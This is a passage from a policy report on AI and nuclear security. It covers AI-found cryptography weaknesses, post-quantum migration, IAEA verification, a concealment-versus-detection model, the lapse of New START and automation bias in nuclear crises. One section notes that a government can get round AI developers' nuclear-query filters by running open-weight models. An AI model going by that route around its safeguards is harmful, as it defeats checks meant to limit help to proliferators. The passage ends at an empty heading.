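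The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a joint statement that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies didn't name the affected methods but expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar capabilities. The joint statement is compatible with the advisory, since a weakness can be serious without being easy to use. But its wording doesn't rule out an attack that is expensive or works only in certain cases. The statement is therefore more reassuring for an ordinary business than for a nuclear command, because a rival state might spend a great deal to read the messages on a single link.

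On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet, and the government's post-quantum standards don't have them. The companies gave no technical details. Gongora reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare and had heard about the findings from AI companies, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

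Nobody has confirmed whether the new methods work on ordinary computers. If they do, the official timetable rests on a mistaken assumption, because governments set their deadlines mainly with quantum computers in mind. Experts disagree about when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist, but they can follow the progress of the hardware, whereas a mathematical shortcut could arrive without such warning.

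Officials and companies may also disagree about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). A pause would limit what a thief could steal from the companies. They reply that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That argument is stronger if defenders can use the time, which is doubtful for equipment that will take until 2030 to replace.

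### The lattice papers are a separate matter

On 30 November, two days before the advisory, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that the research and the warning were unrelated. This matters because the secret findings concern the old encryption rather than the new encryption studied in the published papers.

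A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions used here. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems of this kind. An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics, and Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run.

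Outside cryptographers were less worried about the near future. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* quotes several of them. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said the attack would need unrealistic computing resources, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the two standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned against stopping the transition, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA.

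The papers do affect a dispute about how to build the new systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommends hybrids, which combine several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. The NSA doesn't require hybrids, because they make software more complicated, and more security products fail through coding or configuration errors than through broken mathematics. AI strengthens both arguments, since it now finds weaknesses in mathematics and in code. Firmware has an alternative, because the NSA also approves signatures that rely on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. These signatures don't depend on lattices, and cryptographers have long tried to break them. However, each one-time component of a key must sign only once, so the signer has to keep a reliable count.

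In March 2026, Stern (2026) told a cryptology conference that no major changes to the NSA's list of approved methods were likely during the transition, and the November papers don't require any. But equipment that enters service now may have to rely on those methods for forty years, and nobody can predict what weaknesses AI will find in them in that time.

### What is public about nuclear links

No official or company involved has said that the discoveries compromised nuclear command or that anyone has used them against it. The December advisory applies to national security systems, which include military command and control and weapons equipment. Nuclear command is among these systems, but its most important links may not use the affected methods.

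The public deadlines are for commercial encryption. High-grade equipment, probably including the equipment on the most sensitive nuclear links, follows separate military guidance. The NSA considers symmetric encryption safe against quantum computers if the keys are long enough. MeriTalk reported that, in a November 2025 memo, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer gave its offices until the end of 2030 to stop using shared keys as a substitute for post-quantum methods, but exempted systems that already distributed symmetric keys before 2010. Some older nuclear links may be among these. If so, a breakthrough against public-key encryption would not by itself let anyone read or forge their messages.

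Newer equipment is harder to judge from outside. A radio, for example, could protect its messages with symmetric keys but use public-key signatures to check its firmware. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warns that digital replacements for outdated parts could create more problems than they solve, and cites a GAO finding of "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all weapons then under development. NTI worries that an intruder could disrupt command, fake a warning or cut leaders off from their forces. NTI campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and neither it nor GAO showed that a particular nuclear link was open to attack.

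### Why new deadlines don't produce new equipment

OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The Pentagon can't easily do the same because it first has to find out what encryption it uses. The 2025 memo ordered an inventory covering everything from weapons programmes to mobile phones. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that around 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection and that the internal networks of large organisations need the most work, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. The NCSC said on 3 December that it still advises completing the highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031, even after the American warning.

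Certification adds another delay. Commercial products for national security systems normally need government approval, and the approval programme won't require the new methods until January 2028, a year after the purchasing rule takes effect, according to atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027*. The Pentagon is also looking for encryption software that works on existing hardware and hopes to install it by the end of 2029, ExecutiveGov reports. The software would help protect messages, but it wouldn't replace a signature check built permanently into a chip.

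For equipment still being designed, the NSA recommends cryptographic agility, which means leaving enough memory and processing power to change cryptographic methods later through a software update. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), Alex Pruden, who runs the security company Project Eleven, says institutions can no longer assume today's algorithms will stay secure for decades. The NSA's advice is especially relevant to the aircraft that will replace the E-6B, since it may fly until the 2080s. But agility helps a nuclear system only if certifiers can approve a new method quickly, and the update mechanism must also be protected.

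### Advantages on the defenders' side

Defenders have some advantages that the exposure formula leaves out. A military can give an AI model its own source code and design documents, which an attacker usually has to steal or reconstruct. As far as anyone knows, American companies also found the encryption weaknesses first, and they reported them to the US government. But the weaknesses already existed, so a rival could have found them and kept them secret.

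Old, isolated equipment is difficult to attack from a distance because an attacker with excellent AI-written code still needs a way to deliver it. But isolation is rarely complete. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, got in even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Nuclear facilities have to bring in maintenance computers and spare parts, which could carry malicious code. Old equipment can also be the hardest to repair after an attack, because few engineers still know it well.

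AI can help defenders most before equipment enters service. If defenders find a flaw while the code is still being written, engineers can fix it before the system is exposed to attack and without having to certify the system again. Most of the software for the Sentinel missile is still unwritten, so its developers could use the best available AI model to check each part for flaws before submitting it for certification.

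## Detecting secret weapons programmes and verifying treaties

Inspectors who look for secret nuclear work see mostly what a government shows them. AI can help inspectors get more out of satellite images, camera footage and trade records, but it may also help a government build a weapon in secret. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly the inspecting organisations adopt new tools, and they have usually changed their methods only after a failure.

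### How inspection works and how it has improved

The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, and the first comprehensive safeguards agreements under the NPT followed in 1972 (IAEA, 2022). Under such an agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements and take samples. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record movement. These back up the accounts and let inspectors measure the material less often (Nuclear Engineering International). In 2021, by the IAEA's count, a core group of about 275 inspectors checked about 27,900 seals, and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations were under safeguards.

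These methods are best at detecting the removal of material from a known plant. They are much weaker at detecting a plant that the government never declared, as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme showed in 1991. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a series of stronger measures between 1992 and 1997. The last was the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for a further agreement with each state. These agreements give inspectors more information and access to more places.

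The IAEA therefore took six years to go from the discovery to an approved text. Gaining rights of access took longer, because each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. Much of this delay was diplomatic, and better software would not have shortened it.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give two more examples of improvements that followed shocks. Cold War fears led the United States to build its Corona spy satellites, and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led investigators to start combining trade, shipping and other records. Allison and Herzog worry that this pattern suits AI badly, because commercial developers improve their models continuously, without waiting for a crisis.

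### How the IAEA uses AI

The IAEA already uses AI to find and rank relevant public information and to review surveillance footage, according to the summary of its January 2025 *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, which included 30 outside experts. The workshop also produced ideas for the agency to explore, such as software that spots unexpected movements of nuclear material or predicts camera failures. Small models built for one task often looked more promising than large general ones, because they are easier to check and need less computing power.

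AI is most useful where it has plenty of examples to learn from. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions, and it has thousands of earthquakes to train on. Secret weapons programmes are much rarer. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites a 2021 American pilot study in which machine learning applied to news articles missed known proliferation risks. Today's models would probably do better, but they still have only a handful of real cases to learn from.

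False alarms are another difficulty. If software checked the footage from 1,300 sites once a day and wrongly raised an alarm 1 per cent of the time, it would produce about 4,700 false alarms a year, or 17 for each of the 275 inspectors. Somebody would have to look into every alarm, though the software could still save a great deal of work if people now watch most of the footage themselves.

The workshop concluded that AI can't replace the IAEA's analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. Some of the reasons were technical, such as models giving plausible but false answers, and models have improved a lot since then. The institutional reason is more durable. A finding that a state has broken its promises can lead to sanctions or war, so other governments need evidence they can examine and challenge. In 2002 American officials presented Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes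 as a sign of a nuclear weapons programme, and the claim became part of the case for invasion. Montgomery notes that the tubes were for rocket motors. An inspectorate that adopted a new tool too quickly could make a similar mistake and lose the trust its findings depend on.

The IAEA doesn't seem to publish how long it takes to approve new equipment or software. It either develops a tool for its own use or tests one already on sale, and the time probably varies widely between, for example, a camera and a program that searches news reports. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may sit unused for years because of validation rules, commercial secrecy, bureaucratic inertia and states' concerns about sovereignty, but they don't measure the delay.

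The agency updates its technical plans every two years, which gives a rough idea of its pace. The current programme covers 2026 and 2027. At METR's latest doubling time of 129 days, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 50-fold in two years. But staff can switch to a better model without rewriting the plan, because it describes the results the agency wants rather than a particular product. They would still have to test the new model.

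Money may be a tighter constraint than planning. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend increasingly on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). It lists the 17 needs that most require outside support, including AI analysis tools and staff training in how to use them. The agency has also started an AI initiative called SGAi and a project to combine its scattered data, without which AI tools could analyse only part of the evidence. Governments again sidelined new technology for detection and verification at a 2025 meeting to prepare for the NPT review conference, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*.

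### What ended with New START

New START had the different task of counting weapons that both sides openly possessed. It limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes the other measures. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, gave each weapon a unique tag and shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year. They also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

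Most of this verification had stopped long before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia refused in 2022 to let them resume and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the United States then withheld its data and notifications. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) uses this history to defend President Trump's decision not to prolong the treaty's limits, because Russia's offer to keep them did not include verification.

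Inspections under New START had already stopped, so its expiry mainly removed legal obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States and Russia have no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites and other sensors also lapsed, which could matter more for verification than losing the right to inspections. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two sides notify each other of missile launches, was still working in late 2025.

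AI had no part in this loss, and better image analysis would not have persuaded Russia to readmit inspectors. But satellites have reduced the damage. In January 2025 the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. According to Deep Cuts' *After New START*, a fact sheet by American, German and Russian arms control specialists, satellites and similar means can probably check the limits on launchers. The warhead limit is harder to check without inspections and notifications, because many missiles can carry more warheads than they do now and the extra warheads can't be seen from outside. Each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles.

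### Counting weapons with satellites and AI

Morić and Korda propose to close part of this gap with "cooperative technical means". Under national technical means, a state promises only not to obstruct the other side's sensors, whereas under this proposal it would help them, for example by opening a missile silo's door when the other side's satellite passes overhead. States could agree to this by treaty or informally, and no foreign inspector would have to enter a base.

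| What needs checking | Under New START | With satellites and cooperation | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of silos | Declarations and inspections | Satellites see construction | Little, for large projects |
| Whether a silo holds a missile | Inspectors visited selected silos | The owner opens the door at an agreed time | Depends on the quality of the image |
| Bombers | Tags and inspections | AI counts aircraft, and painted codes identify each one | What an aircraft carries |
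| Mobile launchers | Tags and declared bases | Satellites count marked launchers at their bases | The total number, and where launchers go on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Inspectors counted objects under a cover | The owner uncovers the front of the missile for a satellite | Whether an object is a real warhead |
| Stored and short-range weapons | Inspectors could not enter storage sites, and the treaty left out short-range weapons | Radar detects unusual activity at storage sites | Movements of a few weapons |

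AI has a useful but fairly small part in this scheme. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, so they produce more images than people can study. Software can find and count the aircraft at an air base, then direct a sharper optical camera to them when the sky clears. Morić and Korda demonstrate the first step with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Software can also compare two radar images of the same place to show where vehicles disturbed the ground between the two passes. The IAEA already uses a form of this technique to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

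Satellites have a good record of detecting large objects. Over about two months in 2021, several groups of independent analysts used commercial images to find hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. Smaller details are harder to make out, because the best widely available commercial images show an object about 30 centimetres across as a single dot. Morić and Korda could not tell from one such image whether a submarine's open tubes held missiles or only protective covers. AI can't reliably recover detail that the camera never recorded. Government satellites take sharper images, and a classified one that President Trump posted in 2019 revealed that some American satellites can distinguish details of 10 centimetres or less.

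Arms limits have been monitored without inspectors before. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both sides observed its provisions until 1986 and relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check them. Morić and Korda expect their scheme to miss more violations than inspections would at first, and to improve as each side learns the other's routines. Their claim that it could provide the same degree of transparency as New START if everyone cooperated is too strong, because a satellite can't confirm that an object on a missile is a nuclear warhead. But the difference is smaller than one might expect, because New START inspectors counted covered objects and could use radiation detectors only to check that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

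A government could also publish commercial images as evidence of cheating without revealing what its own satellites can do. Generative AI weakens this advantage, because it makes convincing fakes easy to produce and lets a guilty government dismiss a real image as fake. The two sides would probably need to agree in advance on how to authenticate images, perhaps by having several companies photograph the same site.

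### A model of hiding and finding

Counting missiles that a state admits to having is easier than finding a programme that it denies. Allison and Herzog treat the second problem as a race between technologies that help states hide nuclear work and technologies that help others detect it. They call the difference the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to conceal a programme, D is the ability to detect one, and t is the number of years since 2025. A positive index means that concealment is ahead. P starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits such as the supply of material:

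P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI improves. D starts at 50. With ordinary upgrades, it gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. Allison and Herzog compare these gains to past improvements such as routine high-resolution satellite imagery. In their "moonshot" alternative, governments invest early and D gains 12 points after one year, 10 more after three and another 10 after six.

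The index determines the chance that others detect an attempt to build a weapon in secret:

Pr(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI(t)))

Here κ sets how sharply detection responds to the index. It is 0.4 with ordinary upgrades and 0.6 with the large ones. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, because there is always some possibility that monitoring will expose a programme. (A simpler version of the formula elsewhere in the article has a sign the wrong way round, which would make detection easier as concealment improved.)

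States begin secret attempts at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Allison and Herzog get this figure by giving about ten technically capable states a 0.5 per cent chance each per year. They compare it with the historical record, in which two programmes begun and discovered between 1991 and 2024 imply a rate of about 0.06. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is then

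R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(t)] dt

R(10) is an average number of attempts, so it can exceed 1. If attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

In the slow case g is 0.23, which means that concealment initially doubles about every three years. After the first upgrade D is 55, so concealment catches up when

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

This gives e^(−0.23t) ≈ 0.236 and t ≈ 6.3 years. The second upgrade raises D to 59 at seven years, but P has reached 60 by then. Detection is almost certain until shortly before the crossover and falls close to its 10 per cent minimum soon afterwards. After the crossover, about 3.7 years of the decade remain, with 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 per cent chance of missing each one. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.17, which matches Allison and Herzog's result.

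The table gives their results for three speeds of AI progress, together with the crossover times that follow from their formulas.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial doubling time of concealment | 36 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| Growth rate g | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Crossover with ordinary upgrades | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 1.07 years |
| Crossover with large early upgrades | 10.3 years | 7.2 years | 1.41 years |
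| R(10) with ordinary upgrades | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| R(10) with large early upgrades | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| R(10) if states respond to opportunity, ordinary upgrades | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| R(10) if states respond to opportunity, large early upgrades | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Large upgrades nearly eliminate the risk in the slow case and halve it in the middle case, but they do almost nothing in the fast case, where they delay the crossover by only about four months. Concealment in the fast case rises from 48 points at the first upgrade to 62 at the crossover, and reaches 105 by the time the second upgrade raises detection to 72.

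The last two rows drop the assumption that states try equally often whatever their chances. The rate of attempts instead rises with the index:

λ(t) = 0.05 × [1 + 3σ(0.1 × (RAI(t) − 40))]

The S-shaped curve σ runs from 0 to 1, so the rate can at most quadruple, and it rises substantially only when concealment is far ahead of detection. This makes little difference in the slow case. In the fast case, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one. The large upgrades cut the expected number to 0.90 and the chance to 59 per cent.

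Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, they expect more from limiting the spread of technologies that aid concealment and from reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons. They also propose a joint programme of governments, inspectors and technology companies to bring new detection tools into use faster. The programme would offer prizes to inventors and hold regular exercises in which experts look for new ways to cheat.

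### How far to trust the results

Allison and Herzog intend the model as an aid to policy thinking, not as a forecast. Its most important assumption is that concealment improves smoothly while detection improves in steps. They support this with history but measured neither curve. If detection also improved smoothly, at the same rate g and towards the same ceiling of 120, concealment would never overtake it. R(10) would then be almost zero in the slow and middle cases and about 0.13 in the fast case, compared with 0.40 in the original model. This alternative is just as arbitrary, but it shows how much of the modelled danger comes from assuming that institutions will stay slow.

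The indices have no physical unit, so nobody can check whether concealment stands at 20 or at 40. This is a particular problem for the fast case, which takes its seven-month doubling time from the pace of frontier AI in 2025. If the fast case starts in that year, concealment should have overtaken detection in 2026. METR's current, shorter doubling time would put the crossover about eight months after the start, before the first of the large upgrades. Either hiding a weapons programme has recently become easier than finding one, without any public sign of it, or AI's progress on software tasks doesn't translate into concealment at the same rate. The second explanation is much more likely, although a lack of public evidence proves little about secret programmes.

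Detection in the model is also nearly all-or-nothing. Allison and Herzog chose κ to reflect the IAEA's aim of catching about 90 per cent of significant diversions, but their formula makes detection virtually certain with the 30-point lead they give detectors today. The chance of detection falls to 90 per cent only when that lead has shrunk to about five points. The model therefore probably understates the present risk, though only modestly. A steady 10 per cent chance of missing an attempt before the crossover would raise the slow result from 0.17 to about 0.20.

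The near-zero result for large upgrades in the slow case depends on ending the calculation at ten years. The upgrades delay the crossover by about four years, to just after that period ends. Over fifteen years, with a constant rate of attempts and no further upgrades, the same formulas give about 0.21 undetected attempts with the large upgrades and 0.39 with the ordinary ones. Governments would have to keep improving detection to stay ahead.

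Other assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. In the model, an attempt can be detected only when it begins, whereas a real programme lasts for years and others can discover it at any point. If even the minimum 10 per cent chance of detection applied separately each year, a ten-year programme would have about a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden. Real attempts can also fail without anyone detecting them. But detecting a programme doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it, as North Korea's arsenal shows.

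Material constraints could matter even more. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings on concealment from 100 to 140, all far above the starting level of detection. If the true ceiling were 50 or lower, concealment would never overtake detection, however fast AI improved. A low ceiling is plausible because better advice doesn't supply uranium, electricity or buildings. Montgomery points out that an enrichment plant gives off the same heat whether its parts came from a 3D printer or a conventional workshop. The final assembly of a weapon is harder to observe, so inspectors concentrate on the production of material.

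Allison and Herzog also overstate the benefit of raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent. They write that this would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Under their own formula, it would cut R(10) by about 6 per cent in every case, because the factor that scales the chance of missing an attempt falls only from 90 to 85 per cent. Halving the risk this way would require a minimum of 55 per cent. Wider environmental sampling may still be worthwhile, but such a small improvement in detection would not be enough for a regime that had otherwise fallen behind.

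Their advice about timing holds up better. In the fast case, bringing the first ordinary upgrade forward by two years delays the crossover by about seven weeks, while doubling its size has no effect because the upgrade comes too late. In the slow case, a larger first upgrade delays the crossover from 6.3 to about 7.6 years, and an earlier one makes no difference. An institution that doesn't know how fast AI will help concealment therefore has reason to seek both earlier and larger upgrades, and approving a new tool quickly may cost less than making it twice as good.

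### Whether states can absorb what AI offers

Montgomery's earlier essay reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Allison and Herzog's article. Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and better satellites to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A state has to gain access to a technology, adopt it and fit it into a large and complicated programme, and the attempt can stall at each stage. Other states also respond with export controls, sabotage and better monitoring, and Montgomery thinks these reactions tend to restore the earlier balance.

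A central obstacle is tacit knowledge, meaning skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the designs were incomplete and came without the designers' experience, and Libya and Iran lacked the industry and trained staff to make good use of them. Even Pakistan needed about six years to master its imported approach, compared with an average of two years for states that developed simpler equipment themselves. Because the network's customers all used similar parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they helped intercept a shipment to Libya.

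Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation overall. North Korea fits this account less well. It chose a better design, learned to make the parts at home and probably enlarged its arsenal as a result, although its first test in 2006 did not depend on the network. A capable buyer can apparently overcome the obstacles that stopped Libya.

Allison and Herzog reply that, unlike earlier imports, AI may supply some of the missing skill itself. It can answer questions, point out mistakes and adapt its explanations to the user, which a stolen blueprint can't do. Most states also already have people who know how to use general-purpose AI, because companies everywhere use it. Allison and Herzog compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of military drone operations.

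The disagreement depends on how much practical skill AI can pass on. AI could shorten a programme considerably if most of the difficulty lies in calculation and troubleshooting. It would help less if the difficulty lies in handling materials, running plants and managing thousands of people, for the same reasons that Ding expects large organisations to adopt new technology slowly. Ukraine's drones are weak evidence that AI would speed up a secret nuclear programme, which can't test its work as quickly or cheaply. Montgomery's examples, however, all predate AI that can teach. Neither side has direct evidence of how AI affects a real weapons programme.

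### Nuclear safeguards in commercial AI models

Developers can make their models less useful to would-be proliferators. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. No independent test of how well any leading developer's nuclear safeguards withstand a determined user seems to have been published in 2026. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February roundtable thought that AI companies should set voluntary limits on nuclear uses, but their example was giving AI the authority to launch weapons, which is a separate problem from helping a state acquire them.

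Filters like these do more to stop individuals than governments. A government can avoid them by running an open-weight model, and it can employ scientists who already know much of what the filters block. Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work, but such controls would have to apply before the models are published. IAEA inspectors could not detect a government using such a model in secret, so they would still have to look for the material, buildings and purchases that a weapons programme needs.

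## Managing a nuclear crisis when information and decisions speed up

Inspectors may take months to decide whether a state is hiding nuclear work, but a leader who hears that missiles are on their way has only minutes to respond. Even a slower crisis can change course within hours. AI can shorten several of the steps before a leader's decision. This could make a crisis safer if governments use the time saved to check information and think, but more dangerous if they use it to act sooner or if the faster information is wrong.

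### From a sensor signal to a message

| Step | Where AI could save time | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Separating missiles from other objects | False tracks that look convincing |
| Officers assess the warning | Combining data from many sensors and reports | Forged recordings or images that pass for evidence |
| Advisers prepare options | Drafting options and predicting the rival's reaction | Fluent advice that nobody has had time to check |
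| The leader decides | Nothing directly, though earlier savings leave more time | A recommendation that is hard to reject under pressure |
| The government contacts its rival | Translating messages | Mistranslations, or a fake message from a third party |

Assessment is the step most exposed to unverified material. Shanahan warns that a rival could use deepfakes, realistic recordings made with AI, to fake statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. Advisers may also have no time to ask how AI shaped the analysis they receive.

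When AI lets one country act faster in a crisis, its rival can have less time to respond. Suppose a country needs 60 minutes to plan and launch a conventional strike, and its rival needs 20 minutes to notice the preparations. The rival then has 40 minutes to ask what is happening, disperse its forces or offer a concession. If AI cuts the 60 minutes to 30, the rival has only 10. The first country might intend to spend the saved half-hour thinking, but its rival can't see that and has to prepare for the faster strike.

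### Deadlines set by physics and by policy

No software can change how long a missile takes to arrive, whether that is half an hour from Russia to the United States or a few minutes between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. But the rule that a leader must decide before the missiles land is a choice. It comes from wanting to be able to launch under attack, which means firing before the incoming warheads arrive. For a government that wants this option,

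decision time = flight time − assessment − briefing − launch

where assessment includes detecting the missiles, and launch includes sending the order. If these steps take 10, 5 and 5 minutes, a 30-minute flight leaves the leader 10 minutes. If AI halves the time for assessment, the leader has 15. With a 15-minute flight, however, the original steps take longer than the flight itself, and even the faster assessment leaves no time to decide. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that AI helps most when the leader already has some time.

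A government that gave up launch under attack, and retaliated only after absorbing a strike, would gain far more time to decide than any software could provide. It would still need leaders and communications that survive the attack, and it would probably lose some of the weapons it had not launched. States with small or exposed forces have more reason to fear that loss.

### The false alarm of 1983 and the case for delay

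*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, suspected a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. Petrov later explained that the warning satellites had shown only a handful of missiles, whereas a real first strike would probably involve hundreds, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

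Soviet intelligence also had a computer program, called VRYAN, for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that fitted their existing fears, so unlike Petrov, they had no reason to doubt the computer. Its biased results contributed to a scare later that year, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Some people conclude from such cases that slow human channels calm crises. A written message passes through advisers and translators, who may notice a mistake or suggest less provocative wording. Delay also gives a rival time to back down without seeming to obey an ultimatum. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, whether its channels were fast or slow.

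President Kennedy drew a different lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between him and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In a June 1963 speech quoted by the Stanley Center for Peace and Security (2020), he argued that a direct link would help prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". His argument is compatible with Petrov's example, because a leader can want messages to arrive quickly and still want plenty of time before deciding how to respond.

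### Better warnings and too much trust

AI could stop some false alarms before they reach a leader. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that look faulty. Flagging faulty readings might have caught the faulty chip that caused the American false alarm of 1980.

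How much such improvements help depends on how rare real attacks are. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, h the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

P = (h × a) / (h × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose that during a tense period the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the warning system detects an attack is 99 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000. An alarm then has about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to about 50 per cent, so a leader who treated every alarm as an attack would still be wrong about half the time. To judge whether an alarm is genuine, leaders also need context, such as whether the rival's other forces are moving and whether it has any reason to attack that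 day. Agahi points out that AI systems may lack this political and military context.

Better systems can also make people less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. If a system makes errors at rate e and its operators catch a share c of them, errors get through at a rate of

e × (1 − c)

If a system makes errors in 1 per cent of cases and its operators catch 90 per cent of them, one case in 1,000 goes wrong. If a new system makes half as many errors, but its operators see mistakes so rarely that they catch only half of them, 2.5 cases in 1,000 go wrong. The combination of system and operators is then less reliable, even though the system itself is more accurate. Operators don't always become this complacent.

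Keeping a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee human judgement. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet. To correct an error like this, a person needs information from a source other than the machine, enough time to compare it with the machine's output, and confidence that superiors will accept a refusal. Petrov had at least a separate source of information, because the radars were independent of the satellites.

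Training can help, but officials who have taken one short course on AI may need closer supervision than those who have taken none. An experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little were prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among those who knew most.

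Agahi's main warning comes from conventional war. On 28 February 2026, when the US military was using AI to find targets in Iran more quickly, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats it as an example of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Old or wrong data can cause such a strike without AI, so the case is better evidence about hurried checking than about the quality of the models. Nuclear planners face the same temptation to hurry checks, since a tool that finds targets faster only helps a force that also approves them faster.

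### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

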